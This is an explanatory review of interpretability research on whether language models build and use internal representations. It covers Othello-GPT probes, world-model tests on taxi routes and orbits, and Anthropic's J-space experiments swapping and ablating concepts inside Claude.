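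Suppose two such models prefer the same sentence in 90 of 100 pairs. On those pairs, an answer that fits one model's probabilities also fits the other's, so only the remaining ten can show whether a model has special access to its own preferences. If the first model's answers match its own preferences in nine of the ten, it seems to have such access. If they match in five, they predict its preferences no better than they predict the second model's. Song and colleagues conclude that models fail this kind of test for both grammar and word prediction.

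They present this as a complication for earlier claims that models can introspect. *Looking Inward* (2024) had made that claim for models trained to predict their own behaviour, but it also reported limits. The models did not beat a simple baseline at predicting certain properties of their answers, mostly when the answers were long. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them, which is the sort of self-knowledge that would make their explanations useful.

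### Whether stating and using dissociate in both directions

In a double dissociation, one patient fails one task and manages another, while a second patient does the reverse. With only one patient, the difference might just mean that one task is harder. Comparing the two patients rules out that explanation, provided both do the same tasks. The celebrity facts show a similar pattern, since two sets of facts give opposite results on the same two kinds of question, but both kinds ask the model to state a fact rather than use one.

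Models can define literary techniques that they can't apply, and their predictions reflect grammatical distinctions that their answers miss. These findings don't establish that stating and using a concept are separate abilities, because the two lines of research classify the same kind of task differently. Mancoridis and colleagues count "Is this an example of slant rhyme?" as using a concept, while grammar researchers count "Is this sentence grammatical?" as stating one. In both lines of research, models do worse when asked to judge an example, so that single weakness could produce much of both results. It would not explain the failures at writing and editing, though the extra conditions might explain some of those.

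The grammar results also meet only a low standard for use. Training rewards models for predicting words, and a preference for "has" over "have" may not help a model with anything else. So far, then, researchers have found two single dissociations, with different concepts and mostly in different models.

A better test would have one model state the rule, judge examples and produce examples for each of many concepts. If the tasks differ only in difficulty, the model should nearly always pass the easier task on any concept where it passes the harder one. A double dissociation would require some concepts that the model can state but not use, and others that it can use but not state. Each concept would need many questions per task, because chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of success on each of two tasks and gets one question per task on each of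 32 concepts. By luck alone, it would pass only the first task on about five concepts and only the second on about five others.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that prompts and further training both closed part of the gap between knowing and predicting in stories, but the researchers note that this doesn't prove the model had the knowledge beforehand. A more direct test would be to alter the internal activity that makes a model define the ABAB rhyme scheme as it does, then have it write a verse. If both the definition and the rhymes changed to AABB, one representation would be serving both uses. If the definition changed to AABB but the model still wrote ABAB, stating and using would depend at least partly on different states.

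## Case: game boards and street maps

Researchers have changed the internal activity of a small language model that learned a board game from lists of moves, to see whether its behaviour would change accordingly. Games suit this kind of experiment because each has a definite state, which is everything about the current position that affects which moves are legal next. Researchers call an internal representation of these states, and of how they change, a world model. A system with a world model will make legal moves, but so might a system that has only learned which moves tend to follow others.

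### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change squares across the board, so knowing who played on a square isn't enough to tell who holds it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. They wrote each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and told the model nothing about the rules, the shape of the board or the two colours. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that opened at C5,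 one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of computation were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with 25% on the untrained network. The probes' own computation therefore does not explain their accuracy by itself.

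Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work on the same model when trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. So the model had the information, but the first linear probes failed because of the categories the researchers chose.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information the probes could read. They altered its activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Altering one layer wasn't enough, because the next layer could restore the original disc from information they hadn't changed, so they repeated the change in each layer from the fourth to the last.

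The intervention reduced the average number of mistakes in the model's predictions for the altered board from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. In another thousand cases, legal play could never produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised what follows these positions, because no game contains them. It might still rely on many small patterns, each covering a few squares, and some later researchers think it does.

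In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work. All seven models learned from Othello games, so their agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on one network design.

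### How little a legal move can prove

Othello-GPT's legal moves would have been weak evidence without the probes and interventions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why with an invented game. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full, and a move is illegal only if the chosen column is already full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states.

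Two boards in this game can allow the same next move, and the same next hundred moves, and still be different. Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead, using a theorem that Myhill and Nerode proved in the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. If two states differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, although it may be long. If two histories lead to the same state, no such sequence exists. Each half of the theorem gives a test that uses only the model's behaviour. For a taxi route, the test of whether a model treats one state as one state, called compression, goes like this:

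1. Choose a state, which here means the taxi's current junction together with its destination.
2. Choose two different histories that lead to that state.
3. Have the model continue the first history 30 times.
4. Check whether the model would accept each continuation after the second history too, where accepting means giving every turn a probability above 1%. If it rejects even one, the pair scores zero.

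The test of whether it keeps different states apart, called distinction, runs as follows:

1. Choose two different states and a history that leads to each.
2. Work out the shortest sequences, of up to five turns, that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second.
3. Count how many of them the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. This share is the recall.
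4. Find sequences that the model itself accepts after only the first history, and count how many of these differences are real. This share is the precision.

The random program would accept every column after every history, so its recall would be zero.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated directions between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. The first model learned from shortest routes, the second from shortest routes on maps whose distances the researchers had varied to imitate traffic, and the third from random wandering. Given new pairs of start and destination, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

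| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the junction | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. All three models seem to have learned the city's layout well when judged by legal turns and the probe. The two trained on shortest routes do badly on the other measures, which also show that the third often treats one place as two.

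The compression score is strict, though. If each continuation lasts 50 turns, 30 of them contain 1,500 turns, and a model that wrongly rejected one turn in 2,000 at random would fail about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues compared only a single turn ahead, the model trained on random routes scored 100%. Its compression score of 0.50 could therefore come from a nearly perfect map with a few errors.

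They tested that explanation by reconstructing the map each model's routes implied. Their program kept the true junctions and added a false street only when no true street fitted a route. For the model trained on random routes, the resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed a flyover to cross others. The researchers then took correct routes and changed a direction at random in as many of them as the model had got wrong. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the model's map was, so the model's mistakes were not isolated random errors.

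Even with this control, the false streets could reflect errors in the model's map, in its record of where the taxi is, or in both. A driver with a perfect map who thinks she is one junction further north than she is will keep making wrong turns, and someone who reconstructed the map from her route would add false streets to fit those turns. The control doesn't reproduce this kind of repeated error because it relabels only a single direction.

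### Forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of each model's turns with other legal turns, chosen at random, while making sure that the destination remained within reach. These are the percentages of routes that stayed valid, by the chance of a detour at each turn:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
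| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest training routes averaged about 40 tokens. With a detour at 1% of turns, the chance of at least one detour over 40 turns is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so nearly every route with a detour must have become invalid.

A model trained only on shortest routes has never processed a route that strays from one, but by Millière and Rathkopf's requirement of independence, this unfamiliarity is a poor excuse for its failure. Continuing from an unexpected place is one of the main uses of a map, so it is part of the ability being tested. These models produced excellent routes when starting fresh but were almost useless after one wrong turn, which suggests that their knowledge of the streets was largely reflexive.

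### No map, or an inaccurate one

Vafa and colleagues count a model as recovering a world only if it accepts every legal sequence and no illegal one. This definition requires perfect accuracy, so a person with a mental map of a city would fail it if she believed in a single street that doesn't exist.

The model trained on random routes seems to be in her position, but with many more false streets. It told different places apart almost perfectly and coped with detours at half its turns, which would be hard to do without a representation of where the taxi was. Its failures are evidence that this representation is inaccurate. The two models trained on shortest routes have a worse problem, because the onward routes they accept from a junction depend heavily on how the taxi reached it. A single map, even an inaccurate one, would allow the same routes however the taxi had arrived. On ordinary routes,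 probes could identify the junction from these two models' activity more than 90% of the time, so the information was there. Applying the same probes after a detour would show whether the models stop representing the taxi's location or still represent it but fail to use it.

The tests are demanding, but a model can pass them. When Vafa and colleagues applied them to the Othello-GPT that Li's team had trained on random games, it scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall. It also completed legal games at least 96% of the time, however often they replaced its moves. The probes, the interventions and the tests of continuations have quite different weaknesses, but they all support the same conclusion about this model.

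Li and colleagues had trained another copy on about 110,000 championship games. It scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for recall, and replacing 1% of its moves cut the share of legal games to 66%. Yet a probe could read its board with an error of 9.4%, compared with 25% for the untrained network. Some of the low compression score may come from the test. In random games, the next move depends only on the board, but in championship games the earlier moves also reveal something about the players, so a good predictor could give moves different probabilities after two histories that lead to the same board. A test that treats any move with a probability below 1% as rejected can't show whether the model gave it a low probability because it was illegal or because it was a bad move. These limits of the test don't explain why detours led the model to make illegal moves.

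*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) makes a related objection, that the probability threshold is ad hoc. Vafa and colleagues did try other thresholds and acceptance rules. The paper proposes searching instead for a legal history after which the model predicts an illegal move. One such history proves, without a threshold, that the model's picture of the world is wrong somewhere. Because it proves only that, this method is even less able than Vafa's to distinguish an absent representation from a flawed one.

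Some evidence suggests that a different training method can improve the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used Vafa's random taxi routes to compare four methods. The method that also trains the model to predict its own next internal state had the highest compression score, 0.71, and gave a reconstructed map closer to the real one. The paper describes the compression test slightly differently, so this score may not be comparable with Vafa's 0.50.

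Vafa and colleagues also adapted the tests for general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. When two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further statements the same way for both sets in only 21% of cases. The scoring is again strict, because one mismatch across five statements counted as a failure. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, and made its mistakes at random, would also score about 21%.

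### What a trained model learns next

Taxi detours test a finished model on roughly the task it learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested what a trained model can easily learn next. A few examples fit many possible patterns, so every learner has to favour some patterns over others. This tendency is called its inductive bias. If a model represents planets by their masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a little further training to learn other quantities that depend on these. The researchers call their method an inductive bias probe, but it tests the model's behaviour and doesn't read its internal activity.

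They trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. It predicted well even in solar systems it had not met before. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule which simply repeats the planet's last position. Astronomers could predict orbits before they could explain them. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, and Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also applies to other problems:

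force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions relied on anything like the state used in Newtonian mechanics by fine-tuning it separately on 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of that state. The resulting models often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers also gave the model 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

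Finally, they trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), doesn't include distance. When they gave the true state to a simple learner that copies from the most similar examples, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

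Vafa and colleagues describe the model as behaving as if it had a different law for each sample, but its predictions may follow no law at all. The search always returns some formula, so even then it would produce a different meaningless formula for each sample. The simple learner was given the masses and distances, which the model had to extract from a list of positions. Its success shows that the examples were sufficient for a learner that already had the state.

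In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other 440 moments were poor. Their training text contains plenty of physics, so they may have failed to recognise that Newton's law applied, or had trouble applying it 440 times.

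### Legal moves or the whole board

In the same paper, the researchers returned to Othello with newly trained models. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the models on 100 examples and checked whether each model gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer (the type of network used in most language models) scored 0.70. A transformer with no prior training on Othello games scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84.

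The researchers suspected that their models grouped boards by which moves were legal. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at telling two different boards apart when they allowed the same moves, and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. The researchers also fine-tuned models to output the whole board. The boards they produced often had discs of the wrong colour in places that made no difference to the legal moves. A model trained only to predict legal moves can do so without getting those discs right.

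However, another of their experiments suggests that the models retained more than this. They trained the networks to identify which player had more discs, which depends on every square. The transformer was 95.6% accurate if it had first been trained to predict moves and 75.4% accurate if it had not. The earlier training also raised its accuracy at identifying whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, from 85.5% to 96.5%. So the transformer had learned information about the board from predicting moves that it could use for other tasks. Random labels are a harsher test because they follow no pattern, so the model has to identify the exact board. The two results are compatible if the model represents the board roughly, with the most accuracy where legal moves depend on it.

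### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply directly to the planetary experiment and trace part of the failure to how Vafa's team encoded positions. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. A linear probe of the model's tokens accounted for only 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit reconstructed with the probe appeared as four blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without reliable positions can't calculate distances, let alone forces.

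Liu and colleagues' evidence on this point is weaker than it looks, because linear probes had also missed the board in Othello-GPT. They acknowledge that the positions might be stored in a more complicated form, which seems likely because the model predicted positions almost perfectly.

They then trained their own networks on plain coordinates, adding some noise so that small errors would not build up. The probe results depended on how much of the orbit the network received. When it received 100 past positions, a linear probe accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the forces. When it received only the last two positions, the figures were about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the forces. The network with the longer history made better predictions, and it seems to have learned Kepler's description of orbits rather than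 Newton's explanation.

If that is right, Vafa and colleagues tested for a representation the model did not need. A model that represents ellipses has a real and useful representation of orbits, although that representation may not help with forces. Similarly, the first Othello probes were trained to find black and white.

The evidence for Newton's forces is less secure. For a planet of fixed mass, force is proportional to acceleration, which anyone can estimate from three positions:

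acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) ÷ (time step)²

A network that holds the last two positions and its own prediction therefore has the information needed to work out the force almost automatically, and a linear probe could recover the force's direction and much of its size by adding and subtracting. Liu and colleagues did not alter the network's activity to see whether its predictions changed. They also didn't repeat Vafa's test of learning from a few examples, and their orbits were simpler, with one planet and a fixed mass for the sun. Their reply shows that a model can fail the test for Newton's laws and still represent something about orbits, but it doesn't show that a network would apply the forces that probes can read from it to a new problem.

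### Using a map and making one

Questions about a map that a system already holds, however difficult, can't show whether the system can build a new one. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026), a preprint, describes two systems that hold the same accurate map of six locations and use the same method to search it. Both can say whether any two places connect and find the shortest route between them, even if nobody has asked for that route before. Each then receives reports about a new environment with the same six place names, covering all 15 possible connections. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old map because it has no procedure for making one.

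Learning from a description is a further ability. Wu imagines a system that can adopt any of six rules for classifying devices if someone states the rule in full, but can't work out which rule applies from labelled examples, even when the examples rule out the other five. Wu's table separates what each achievement warrants from what needs more evidence:

| What researchers have established | What they may conclude | What needs further support |
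|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and this affects its behaviour | It can recognise that thing across those variations | It can learn to track something new |
| It applies a rule or structure by a method known to be correct | It can classify and infer wherever the method works, including in untested cases | It can discover the rule or structure |
| It repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | It can learn when given such a description | It can learn from examples or observations |
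| It repeatedly learns from observations that settle the answer | It can learn from such observations | It can choose what to observe |
| It keeps and reuses what it has learned across certain interruptions | It can do so under those conditions | It can retain more, or for longer |

The rows describe separate abilities, and a system can have one without another. For example, it may keep a map for years without being able to make one, or make good maps but lose them whenever its memory is cleared.

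In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter *The Batch* that the Othello work supports the view that language models build world models. He connected this with a qualified claim that language models understand the world. Wu uses the table to assess Ng's claims. Wu places the intervention results in the second row, as evidence of a board representation that the model applies when predicting moves, and accepts Ng's claim about understanding if this is all that "understanding" means. The results don't show that the trained model could infer the rules of another game, choose informative moves or remember what it learned, and Wu notes that Ng never said they did.

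Wu claims only that using a map doesn't logically guarantee the ability to make one. Wu can therefore stipulate that one of the two map users can't learn, although an argument about a real model would fail if it relied on such a stipulation. Skill with a map can still make the ability to learn new ones more probable, and how much more depends on how the system acquired the skill.

Othello-GPT's model of the board came from observations, since Li and colleagues gave it only moves. But the learner was the network together with the training procedure that adjusted it over 20 million games. The finished network, with its parameters fixed, might only be able to use an existing map. Researchers could test this by giving it the moves of several games played under a changed rule, then checking whether its next predictions follow the new rule or the old one.

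## Case: the language of a passage and the length of a line

The interventions on Othello-GPT showed that it used its record of the board to predict moves, but predicting moves was all that model did. A general language model can use one piece of information in several ways. When it reads a Spanish passage, it can use the fact that the text is in Spanish to continue the passage, identify the language, or name an author who wrote in it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) changed this information inside a model to see which uses would change. Adams and Dickinson had similarly changed the value of a food pellet for rats and then counted lever presses.

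The researchers work at Anthropic and ran most of their experiments on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They based their hypothesis on global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience in which specialised systems in the brain work mostly separately. Information becomes available for reasoning and speech (Block's access consciousness) when it enters a small shared workspace that many of those systems can read. The researchers looked for something with the same function in a language model. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

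### The Jacobian lens

To change what a model represents about a passage, researchers first have to find that information in the model's activity. The Jacobian lens covers every token in the model's vocabulary at once, without the labelled examples of each property that a probe would need.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Suppose that raising one number in a layer by 0.01 raises the model's score for the word "Spanish" by 0.02 at some later point in the text. The rate of change is then 2. Gurnee and colleagues calculated rates of this kind for all the numbers in a layer and averaged them over 1,000 texts, counting effects at the current token and at every later one:

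J = average of (change in the last layer's numbers ÷ small change in this layer's numbers)

The model has fixed weights that turn its last layer into a score for each token. Combining those weights with J gives each token a list of weights for the earlier layer, and the researchers treat this list as the token's pattern. To read the layer, they multiply its numbers by the matching weights for each token and add up the results to get that token's score. They then list the tokens with the highest scores. If a layer had only three numbers, 3, 5 and 1, and the weights for "Spanish" were 2, 0 and −1, the score for "Spanish" would be 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 5.

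In any single text, a change might make "Spanish" more likely only because of how that sentence was going to end. Averaging over many texts leaves mostly the effects that recur across contexts. A high score therefore suggests that the model is in a state that would generally lead it to produce the word given the occasion, even if it never does. For example, when Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers.

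A vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has numbers, so a mixture of enough patterns could reproduce any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only mixtures of a few patterns, usually 25 at most, in positive amounts. They call the set of these mixtures the J-space. The J-space has recognisable content only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end, where the patterns start to reflect little more than the next word. Even in those middle layers, it accounts for less than 10% of the variance in a layer's activity.

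The researchers swap one concept for another by measuring how much of each pattern the activity contains and exchanging the two amounts. If it contains an amount s of the "spider" pattern and an amount a of the "ant" pattern, then:

new activity = old activity + (a − s) × spider pattern + (s − a) × ant pattern

Everything else stays the same. After this swap, Claude answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

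### Spanish for French

For their main test, Gurnee and colleagues chose eight passages, each in a language that was obvious from the text but that the text never named. Claude had to name the language, answer questions that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. These are its responses to a Spanish passage:

| Task | Before the swap | After swapping Spanish for French |
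|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the language Claude named and the inferences it drew followed the swap on essentially every trial, while its continuations and its detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. Eight passages is a small sample, but a swap that worked only half the time would succeed on all eight about 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸), so luck is unlikely to explain the contrast.

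The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task. Someone who read only the model's activity could have concluded that Claude was using the label "Spanish" to continue the passage. Researchers had to intervene to find that only some tasks depended on the label.

The result for continuation is limited, though, because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage was still in Spanish, and the activity at its words may still have contained the "Spanish" pattern, so Claude could have used either the words or that pattern to continue the text. The experiment shows that continuing the passage did not depend on the label at the question, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the J-space at other tokens.

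The foreign-sentence test is harder to interpret. Claude had to answer a direct question about the passage, which looks like a report, yet the swap made no difference. One explanation is that Claude only had to detect that two parts of the text differed, which a model can do without identifying either language. But the swap is also a poor test of whether Claude used the language labels, because exchanging them preserves the difference between them. If Claude had represented the text as a Spanish passage with a French sentence, a complete swap would change this to a French passage with a Spanish sentence, and the right answer would still be yes. Deleting both patterns at every token would be a fairer test. If Claude still answered correctly, information would have reached an explicit answer without passing through the labels, and an explicit answer would not be a reliable sign of flexible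 knowledge.

### Counting the characters in a line

Some text has lines of roughly equal length, so a model that continues it has to keep track of how many characters a line contains. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven such passages and this time made the swap at every token. In one of them, they exchanged each count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers shown by the lens | Before the swap | After the swap |
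|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
| State the length of a line | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

An exact swap would have produced 66, so the intervention was slightly imprecise. The question about the first letter is the most informative of the three because Claude answered it without writing a number. This means Claude was using the count in the J-space as a step towards something else, and the count was not just the word it was about to produce.

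When Claude was continuing the text, the lens showed no numbers, so the swap exchanged amounts close to zero and could hardly have changed the line breaks. More importantly, Claude broke its lines correctly without any count appearing in the J-space. The researchers found the same pattern with grammar. When Claude had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked what part of speech would come next.

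Anthropic published invited responses to the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, think the line counts show the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible form when a task requires it. That would make the count unlike Stich's subdoxastic states, such as those of the men in Hess's experiment, who could not start reasoning about the size of the girl's pupils just because someone asked them to.

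However, Claude may have counted the length of the line twice. One process could track the length to decide where to break the line, while a question about the length starts another that produces a number in words. The stated length would then not depend on the count that controls the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified how information gets into the J-space. Researchers could test whether the two counts are separate by altering the one that controls the line breaks and then asking for the length. If the answer changed too, the second count would depend on the first. If only the line breaks changed, this result and the original swap would together form a double dissociation.

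Another of their experiments comes close to this. They trained a probe to detect properties such as verb tense, then removed its J-space component so that it read only the rest of the activity. Telling Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense made "past" more prominent in the lens but hardly affected the probe. A sentence that really was in the past tense strongly affected the probe, while "past" still ranked low in the lens's list. The model therefore seems to represent the tense separately from its label. However, these experiments only measured activity, so they don't show which behaviour depends on which representation.

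### One country, many questions

A model should be able to use a flexible representation to answer unrelated questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a demonstration in which researchers replaced Claude's representation of France with that of China. They made the same swap in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and the summary reports that Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

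The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category and twelve swaps per question. The new answer became Claude's most likely answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, success varied widely by category, with 42 of 48 swaps succeeding for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words.

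Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps mostly failed when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. They suggest that Claude may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representation of a small number may not match the pattern for the number's name. The first explanation would count against the idea that flexible use depends on the J-space, because Claude could answer several kinds of question about a number without it. The second would mean only that the lens missed the relevant representation.

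The results show that one change is enough to redirect many uses of a concept, which is most of what flexible knowledge requires, but they don't show that the model stores the concept only once. Anthropic argues that if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. That doesn't quite follow, because the lens averages over many contexts. If there were several copies, each of which could lead the model to write "France", the averaged pattern might contain something of all of them, and swapping it could alter every copy at once.

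### The small part that matters

The J-space contains only a small part of what a model represents about a concept. To measure it, the researchers recorded Claude's activity after prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They found the mixture of 16 lens patterns that came closest to the result. This mixture typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Because variance is proportional to the square of magnitude, the J-space component was about a quarter as large as the full result.

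To compare the influence of a concept's J-space component with that of the remainder, researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space components of two concepts brought the new item into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders at the same strength. This difference is partly expected, because the lens selects patterns by their effect on words.

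Questions with an unstated intermediate step provide better evidence, because the answer is a different word from the concept that the researchers swap. In 90 such questions, swapping the J-space component redirected the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the relevant part of the J-space, so the remainder worked mainly by changing the J-space component in later layers.

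This is another reason for caution about probes. A probe trained on all of a layer's activity may identify a concept accurately by using the larger part of its representation, even though that part has little direct effect on what the model can say about the concept or infer from it.

### Taking the J-space away

Swaps change one concept at a time. To find out which abilities need the J-space at all, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens patterns at every token, across a range of layers. They spared any pattern for a word that Claude was already likely to produce next, so that they would not merely be blocking its answer. They then tested it on fourteen tasks:

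| Effect of removing the patterns | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the highest strength | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a text, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Score well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model | Decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, reasoning in several steps, translating, writing sonnets |
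| Depends on whether Claude writes out its working | Mathematics problems, attempted with and without written steps |

The researchers say the tasks in the first row can be solved by shallow classification, comparison or factual recall. But trivia questions also require factual recall, and Claude did badly on them. The rows also differ in that Claude could choose from a few options or copy words from a text in the tasks it still did well on, but had to produce the words itself in the tasks it got worse at. Removing patterns that are defined by their effect on words might do more damage to the second kind of task, whether or not it involves reasoning. Sparing the most likely next words reduces this problem but doesn't protect words that Claude would need later in its answer.

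The mathematics problems suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Claude produces far more words when it writes out its working, yet the ablation impaired its performance much less in that case. Gurnee and colleagues think that the written steps replaced intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

The odd-one-out result matters for the research into everyday objects, which relies heavily on that task. If a model can pick the odd one out with much of its J-space missing, a good match with human choices is weak evidence that it can reason with the concepts involved.

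The researchers also ran the ablation on ordinary text. At most points it changed Claude's prediction of the next word much less than it changed answers to questions that needed several steps. This supports their interpretation of the Spanish continuation, and it avoids that experiment's weakness because the ablation covered every token. The ablation did impair some predictions, such as one that depended on working out the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Whether continuing a text is automatic therefore depends on what the next word requires.

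### What "automatic" means

Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks that don't need the J-space as automatic. They acknowledge that these tasks only partly match what people do automatically, and suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an "operational definition of automaticity" for language models. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true whatever the experiments showed. If the Spanish passage had continued in French after the swap, the researchers could have concluded that continuing a passage is not automatic.

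Their main experiments are less circular than the definition because the researchers predicted that report and inference would need the J-space and that routine processing would not. They also chose tasks for which they thought the distinction was clear. Continuing text is what a language model does most in training, which is a reason independent of the lens to call it automatic. But the researchers say they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space, so for most tasks they have to rely on the definition.

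In one established psychological test, a person must avoid giving an answer that something has just brought to mind. This is thought to require deliberate control that giving the answer does not. Dehaene and Naccache proposed a version for Claude. The researchers wrote prompts such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked Claude either to name the country or to name a different one. They kept the 63 prompts on which it normally did both tasks correctly. Removing the "France" pattern from the earlier J-space layers left Claude able to name France but made it about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the pattern for another country had a much smaller effect. The distinction between deliberate and automatic responses came independently from research on people, so the result could have contradicted the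 theory.

Another of their proposals concerns delays. People and animals can learn without awareness that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap, but apparently not if a second or two separates them. In a preliminary version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Removing the J-space impaired Claude's predictions of the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

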